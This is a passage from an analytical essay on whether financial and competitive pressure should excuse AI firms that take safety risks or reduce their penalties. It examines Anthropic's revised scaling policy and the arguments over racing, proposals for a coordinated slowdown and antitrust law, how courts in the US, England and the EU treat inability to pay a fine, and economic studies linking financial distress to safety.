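- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
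- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could introduce the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

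Neither commitment to delay covers the most important case, in which one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then has no significant lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic says in the policy that it would still strongly consider pausing. It confirms in its notes on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

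The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The piece acknowledges that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

GovAI, a research institute, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have helped create the careless competition it was preparing for.

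### Testing the argument

Anthropic's argument does not rest on financial pressure. It is a justification, because it says that continuing is better for the world than stopping.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He is writing about AI development in general, so "infeasible" does not excuse any one company for continuing. He also believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A company that would stop if its leaders changed their minds can choose whether to continue.

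A firm can't show that it should continue just by claiming that its rivals would carry on. Suppose a careful firm adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, two careless rivals add 2% each, and these risks can simply be added together, for a total of 5%. If the careful firm leaves, the total falls to 4%, unless its departure makes the other two more dangerous. Leaving would increase the total risk only if the rivals' combined risk rose by more than a quarter, from 4% to above 5%.

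The risk from rivals could rise if they gained the firm's staff and customers, or stopped copying its safety practices. Amodei calls this copying a "race to the top", and says that other companies adopt Anthropic's practices when those practices lead job candidates to turn the companies down. But the risk from rivals could fall, since they would no longer have to hurry to keep up with the firm. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

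The firm could also stay in the field without trying to lead it. Amodei thinks a race to the top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If he is right, a careful firm could stay close enough behind the leaders to do safety research and hire good people without pushing the frontier forward. It would have less influence than a leader, but it would also put less pressure on other firms.

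Another problem is that almost every firm can make the same argument. All but the most careless firm can say that a worse one would take its place, and even the most careless can say that the others would continue without it. If they all act on this reasoning, together they create the race that each uses to justify taking part. The argument can justify only firms whose presence actually lowers the total risk.

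Amodei also says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a reason for American companies not to all stop while China continues, but a much weaker reason for any one of them not to stop, because the others would still be competing with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more sceptical of a pause and thinks stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

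A firm that profits from continuing is also a poor judge of its own argument for doing so. Anthropic's policy includes a safeguard against this bias. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the company's risk reports, but when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risks other companies create anyway, the board and the company's independent trust must approve the report too. Anthropic must also explain how its models and precautions compare with its competitors'.

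This is better than leaving the judgement to executives who own shares. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether its competitor commitments apply, and its trustees are unlikely to know more about rivals than the company does. External review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

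### Is Anthropic the careful firm?

Critics have also challenged the premise that Anthropic is careful. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation in its own interest, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

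Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who leads a research institute concerned with AI risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face also signed, as did Beff Jezos, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster. People who disagree this much about AI may have signed for very different reasons.

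Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but the charge that it did so "quietly" seems unfair, because it published its reasons the same day. The signatories also say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and Anthropic's argument requires only that it be more careful than those rivals. A company can be far from safe and still be safer than the one that would replace it. But the less careful Anthropic is, the less the world would lose if it stopped.

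In October, Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. He admitted some mistakes but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for a California AI law, its biological safeguards, the Mythos delay and its dispute with the Pentagon. These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose money to be cautious, and that it can afford to.

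Others think the sacrifices are too small. Along with the November delay, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe course is to stop.

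Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company complaining about commercial incentives was winning the race those incentives had created. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

### Slowing down together

A firm that blames its rivals can also try to reach an agreement with them. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have.

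Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the idea, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Supporting a slowdown in public is easy, and either company could change its mind. But once the leaders of several rival firms have said they would like to slow down, none of those firms can simply assume that the others would refuse.

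Antitrust law makes an agreement harder. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products might do that. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including those about the waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

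The lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, though it does not establish that the companies agreed to anything. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) nevertheless call the request for an exemption a ruse and think the companies can hold safety talks without one. Either way, this risk affects only joint restraint. A company that delays a model on its own has not made an agreement with anyone, and Anthropic needed no waiver for its November delay.

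Governments can also bring rivals together. In September several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's on evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could help each company trust that the others are being careful, although they would not by themselves slow anyone down.

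Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait before using a new model to improve the next. According to Parekh, he proposes 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will wait 14 on its own. Anthropic calls this a first small step, so it may wait longer in future. For now, the difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures the extra caution Anthropic would accept if every company had to, but has not adopted alone. To blame competition for that difference, Anthropic would have to show what it would lose by waiting the extra weeks when others did not.

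## Should financial hardship reduce blame or penalties?

A firm that had reasonable alternatives has no defence, but it can still ask for a lighter penalty. In *Moe*, the Washington Supreme Court refused to treat hunger as a defence but left open the possibility of a lighter penalty. A court could reduce the penalty because the offender was under pressure at the time and so less to blame, or for the separate reason that the offender cannot pay now.

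Suppose a paint factory skips a safety repair because it is nearly bankrupt, but has plenty of money again by the time a court sentences it. A glass factory skips the same repair while it is rich, purely to raise its profits, and then loses its main customer and nearly all its cash before it is sentenced. Most rules on corporate penalties would help only the glass factory, because it cannot pay, even though the paint factory is the one that can argue it was less to blame.

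### Fines that a company cannot pay

American federal judges use the U.S. Sentencing Commission's advisory *Guidelines Manual* (2025) to calculate some corporate fines. They start from a base fine, such as the company's gain from the offence, and multiply it according to a culpability score. Every company begins with five points. It gets more if senior managers took part, it has offended before, or it obstructed the investigation. It loses points for having an effective compliance programme, reporting the offence, cooperating or accepting responsibility. With five points, a company pays one to two times the base fine, and with ten or more it pays two to four times. Financial pressure does not affect the score, so the paint factory's desperation would not lower it.

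Under section 8C3.3 of the manual, a judge must reduce a fine to the extent that it would impair a company's ability to compensate victims. A judge may also reduce the fine if the company could not pay the minimum even in reasonable instalments, but only as much as necessary to avoid "substantially jeopardizing the continued viability of the organization".

The Japanese car parts maker Takata got an enormous reduction. For over a decade it lied to carmakers about airbag inflators that could burst and throw metal at the people in the car. NHPR's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme, Will Pay $1 Billion* (2017) links the defect to at least 11 deaths in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Takata sets out the calculation:

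| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base fine (Takata's gain) | $481.8 million |
| Culpability score | 8 |
| Multiplier | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| Fine under the guidelines | $771 million to $1.54 billion |
| Fine agreed | $25 million |

Takata therefore paid about 3% of the minimum. According to the agreement, the company could not afford both a guidelines fine and restitution of $850 million to carmakers and $125 million to people injured by the airbags. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty* confirms that Judge George Caram Steeh imposed these sums. Steeh thought a fine of $1.5 billion would probably close the company. According to NHPR, he said that this "would probably be a fair outcome" but would not help victims get paid.

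The judge reduced Takata's fine for the victims' sake, not because being short of money made the company less blameworthy. Its culpability score would have been the same if it had been rich. Even with the reduction, Takata filed for bankruptcy four months later.

In October 2019 the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division issued a memorandum, *Evaluating a Business Organization's Inability to Pay a Criminal Fine* (Benczkowski, 2019), on how prosecutors should treat companies that say they cannot pay. The two sides must first agree on the penalty that the law and facts warrant, ignoring the company's finances. The company then has to prove that it cannot pay. Prosecutors should check whether it could borrow, sell assets or issue shares. They may recommend a reduction only as far as necessary to keep the company viable or protect restitution, with a narrow exception for other severe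 consequences. Any cut of more than 25% needs approval from the head of the division.

Under the memorandum, prosecutors may consider layoffs, product shortages and serious disruption to competition, but should generally ignore damage to growth, planned products, future dividends and executives' future bonuses. Of the four pressures on AI firms, only insolvency clearly qualifies. A firm that could pay its bills but not train its next model would generally not qualify, because its loss would be a planned product.

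Prosecutors should also ask how the company got into difficulty, for example whether its owners paid themselves dividends or it had recently spent heavily on expansion. An AI firm that had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute would have to explain that choice too. The explanation is relevant to whether the company can pay, but it does not make the original offence more or less serious.

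### When a court may close the business

English health and safety law is especially relevant to AI because many of its offences involve creating a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under the Sentencing Council's *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015), a court grades the company's culpability and the seriousness and likelihood of the harm it risked, then uses its turnover to find a starting point for the fine. For a company with a turnover of £50 million or more that deliberately broke the law, the starting point is £4 million if death was highly likely and £1 million if it was unlikely. The court must consider a higher fine if many people were in danger.

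The Sentencing Council lists "cost-cutting at the expense of safety" as an aggravating factor. This factor is not limited to poor companies, since the glass factory cut costs too. But the paint factory's explanation for skipping the repair would also be evidence against the company.

The court considers the company's finances later, when it checks whether the fine is proportionate. It may lower the fine if the company has a thin profit margin, and should normally add whatever the company saved by offending. It must consider whether the fine would put the company out of business, but "in some bad cases this may be an acceptable consequence". It should also consider the effect on employees, customers and the local economy, but not on shareholders or directors.

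These figures would be trivial for a leading AI firm, but the guideline lets courts exceed them when a company's turnover is far above £50 million. The British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines ‘significantly increase’* reports that amendments in force since June 2025 could lead to higher fines for such companies.

The European Commission is stricter still when it fines companies for breaking competition law. Point 35 of its 2006 guidelines, quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Westfälische Drahtindustrie GmbH and Others v European Commission* (2016), allows it to take account of "inability to pay in a specific social and economic context" only in exceptional cases. Oxera's *Fine to pay* (2010) explains that the company also needs objective evidence that the fine would "irretrievably jeopardise" its economic viability and make its assets lose all their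 value, so losing money is not enough.

Taken literally, the asset condition is extremely hard to meet, because a bankrupt company can usually sell its assets, as Character.AI did. The European Commission's *Fines* describes the condition more loosely, as a significant loss of value. The Commission sometimes grants reductions. In 2008 it cut the fine on Interdean, a member of a cartel of removal companies in Belgium, by 70% because of its inability to pay and other particular circumstances.

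Oxera also suggests how to estimate the largest fine a company could pay without raising new money. Its method starts with cash and available credit, then subtracts expected short-term losses, debt and tax payments due, working capital, and investments the company must make for legal or commercial reasons. An AI firm could call its next training run a commercially necessary investment, and a run costing billions might leave almost nothing for the fine. The Justice Department's approach is better here because it stops a company from putting its future products ahead of the public it has wronged.

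### Has anyone reduced the blame?

American sentencing guidelines once addressed the paint factory's argument, though in a chapter on individuals rather than companies. Section 5K2.12 allowed a lower sentence for someone who offended under serious coercion, blackmail or duress that did not amount to a defence. In the version published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013), the size of the reduction depended on how reasonable and proportionate the person's response was. But the section excluded "personal financial difficulties and economic pressures upon a trade or business". In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Sanjay Sachdev, Defendant, Appellant* (2002), the First Circuit called economic hardship and financial distress "forbidden grounds" for such a reduction.

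The Commission deleted the section in November 2025, along with nearly all the other provisions that let judges depart from the guideline range, because judges had relied on them less since the guidelines became advisory in 2005. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) says that the Commission intended the change to leave sentencing outcomes the same and did not reject the reasoning behind the old rules. The guidelines no longer expressly bar judges from reducing a sentence because of business pressure, but they do not encourage it.

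| Rule | The company cannot pay | The company was under pressure when it offended |
|---|---|---|
| US guidelines, section 8C3.3 | Judge must protect restitution and may keep the company viable | Not part of the culpability score |
| US Justice Department memorandum | Prosecutors may recommend a limited cut | Relevant only to whether it can pay |
| English health and safety guideline | Court considers closure but may accept it | Cost-cutting at the expense of safety aggravates |
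| EU competition guidelines, point 35 | Commission may cut the fine in exceptional cases | Not covered |

### What do AI laws say about a firm's finances?

The main AI laws contain little about hardship. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the fine is proportionate. The article does not mention inability to pay, though a firm could presumably argue that a ruinous fine was disproportionate.

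Under Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, authorities must consider a company's size, turnover and market share, and may treat any losses it avoided by breaking the rules as an aggravating or mitigating factor. Penalties must take account of the economic viability of small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. These companies also face lower maximum fines. The provisions for smaller companies are the closest the Act comes to a hardship rule, but they apply because a company is small, whether or not it was under financial pressure.

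California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the law does not require courts to reduce them for a firm in financial difficulty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

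A leading AI firm could hardly argue that it was unable to pay these fines. OpenAI's operating loss from July to September 2026 averaged about $1 million every ten minutes. Even the European maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, and OpenAI held $130 billion. Hardship is more likely to become an issue when the victims of an accident sue, because damages could be far larger than any of these fines.

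### Does money trouble make firms less safe?

Most of the evidence from economists' studies of several industries suggests that financial pressure affects safety. If it didn't, firms could not use it even as an explanation, let alone an excuse.

In the best-known early study, published in 1990, Nancy Rose compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the relationship was stronger among smaller carriers. But low profits may not have caused the accidents, since something else, such as bad management, could have caused both.

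In 2016 Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw tried to separate these explanations by studying injuries at individual American workplaces. They looked for changes in a company's cash that had little to do with how well it was run, such as a temporary tax break in 2004 that let multinationals bring foreign profits home at a lower tax rate. Injury rates fell when companies received extra cash, and rose when they lost cash or carried more debt. This is better evidence that a shortage of money causes injuries, because the tax break gave companies cash without improving their management.

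Companies also seem to cut corners when they are nowhere near failure. In 2017 Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that American companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates about 5% to 15% higher than companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The companies with higher rates also gave employees heavier workloads and cut discretionary spending, probably because managers wanted to avoid disappointing investors. An AI firm worried about its valuation faces the same temptation to cut corners.

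Pollution follows a similar pattern. In a 2022 study of American data, Qiping Xu and Taehyun Kim found that companies which struggled to raise money released more toxic chemicals. The effect was larger where regulators enforced the law less strictly and outsiders monitored the companies less. The companies seem to have weighed the cost of cleaning up against the consequences of getting caught, which suggests that they were still responding to incentives and in control of their actions.

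A 2013 study of airlines by Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios bears on whether bankruptcy is a reasonable alternative. They measured quality by lost baggage and late flights, which matter much less than crashes. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress, but was better when they were in bankruptcy, perhaps because protection from creditors frees an airline to look after its customers.

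None of these researchers studied AI firms, and workplace injuries are common enough to count, while catastrophes are not. A company that lets more workers get hurt when it is short of cash will not necessarily take a larger risk of mass death. It could also take that larger risk without any rise in injuries. Managers see injuries every year and soon learn what cutting corners does, but a firm could skip safety work on its models for years without any visible result.

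### When the losses fall on other people

A firm's owners may also take risks near insolvency because they have little left to lose. Steven Shavell described part of the reason in his 1986 account of the judgment-proof problem. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. Since it can lose no more than its assets, it has too little reason to be careful about harm that exceeds them. It also has less reason to buy insurance, which would mostly cover losses it would never have paid.

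Debt makes the problem worse. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and owes lenders $12 billion. If it waits to finish its safety work, it will fail, the lenders will take the $10 billion and the owners will get nothing. If it releases its model now, there is a 90% chance that the release goes well and its assets grow to $13 billion. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm to the public and leaves the assets at $10 billion, which the lenders and victims would share in proportion to what they are owed.

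| Average result | Wait | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| Lenders | $10 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Public | $0 | −$4.2 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $7.7 billion |

The release destroys $2.3 billion of value on average, but the owners and the lenders both gain from it. A firm with $100 billion, the same debt and the same choice would have to pay for the accident in full. Its owners would be $2.3 billion worse off on average if it released the model, so they would prefer to wait.

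Companies in financial trouble do not always gamble. In 2016 Erik Gilje found that American oil and gas companies took less risk in their investments as they approached financial distress, especially if they had borrowed from banks or had to repay their debts soon. Lenders can restrain a company when a gamble threatens their loans, but they have much less reason to do so when most of the loss would fall on the public.

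Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested that situation more directly in 2021. They studied the effects of a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that better protected some parent companies from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution. Shifting more of the cleanup cost to someone else was enough to cause this, even when a subsidiary was not near insolvency.

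Damages for a catastrophe that killed a million people would far exceed the assets of even the richest AI firm. Insolvency matters most for smaller accidents, which a rich firm could pay for and a struggling one could not.

### Sympathy and deterrence

The evidence can make us more sympathetic to a struggling firm. If ordinary companies become less safe when they run short of money, a firm that did the same was probably no worse than most, and its rivals might have better records partly because they had more money. Taking a risk under real pressure also seems less callous than taking it for a slightly larger profit. On this view, the paint factory deserves somewhat less blame than the glass factory.

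But the same evidence is a reason not to reduce the penalty. Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that giving in to a strong temptation is weaker evidence of bad character, but that stronger temptations take heavier punishments to deter. A firm close to failure is under more temptation than its competitors, and the threat of damages already deters it less. Expecting a lower penalty for hardship would weaken deterrence further when the firm is most likely to endanger people.

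Courts usually reduce fines to keep a company alive, and that can protect the owners. Suppose the firm skips a safety test and its release goes well, so that it has $13 billion and owes $12 billion. A $2 billion fine for skipping the test would wipe out the owners' $1 billion stake. If the court cut the fine to $500 million so that the firm could survive, the owners would keep $500 million that they had gained by taking the risk. A defender of leniency could reply that a large fine does not deter a company that cannot pay it. That is true once the owners' shares are worthless, but here the shares are worth $1 billion before the fine.

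Courts could avoid this without closing the business. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed that companies pay some fines in newly issued shares, which would go to a fund for crime victims. Existing shareholders would own less of the company, but it would lose no cash and could keep its staff. Such a fine would suit an AI firm whose services people depend on. It would do little if the shares were nearly worthless, or if the offence was so bad that the firm ought to close.

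Penalties after an accident will always be a weak deterrent for firms that cannot pay for the harm. Regulators can do more beforehand, for example by requiring a firm to carry insurance or keep enough cash to finish its safety work. They could also inspect a firm more often if they know it is in financial trouble. Regulators could take these steps without deciding how much to blame the firm, and even while sympathising with its position.

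### Judging people more gently than companies

Hardship is a better reason for leniency towards some of the people inside a firm than towards the firm itself. A junior tester who would lose her home if she refused to approve an incomplete test has a personal need that no company can have. Her managers also create much of the pressure on her, so punishing her as severely as them would mean punishing her partly for their decisions.

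This concern appears to be a practical one in the United States. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, prosecutors separately indicted at least one related individual in 62% of the 110 cases against organisations in fiscal year 2025. Of the people charged, 54% were not high-level officials, while 23% were owners, 13% were board members and 10% were managers or supervisors. Some of the 54% may have worked for other organisations. Even so, prosecutors do not charge only the people who set the budget.

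Leniency should not extend to everyone in the firm. The threat of prison can still deter an executive whose company has no money left to lose, so it is one of the few penalties that work near insolvency. In the example above, the owners receive the average gain of $0.9 billion, while the tester gets only her usual wage. Founders who hold large stakes therefore have the weakest case for leniency based on the firm's financial trouble.

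Leniency can also make an accident less likely if it is offered only to those who report their own offences early. The American guidelines take five points off a company's culpability score if it promptly reports its own offence, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. Prosecutors could make a similar offer to employees. A tester who tells a regulator within days that she approved an incomplete test gives the regulator a chance to stop the release, and she deserves much more leniency than a colleague who admits doing the same only after someone has been hurt.
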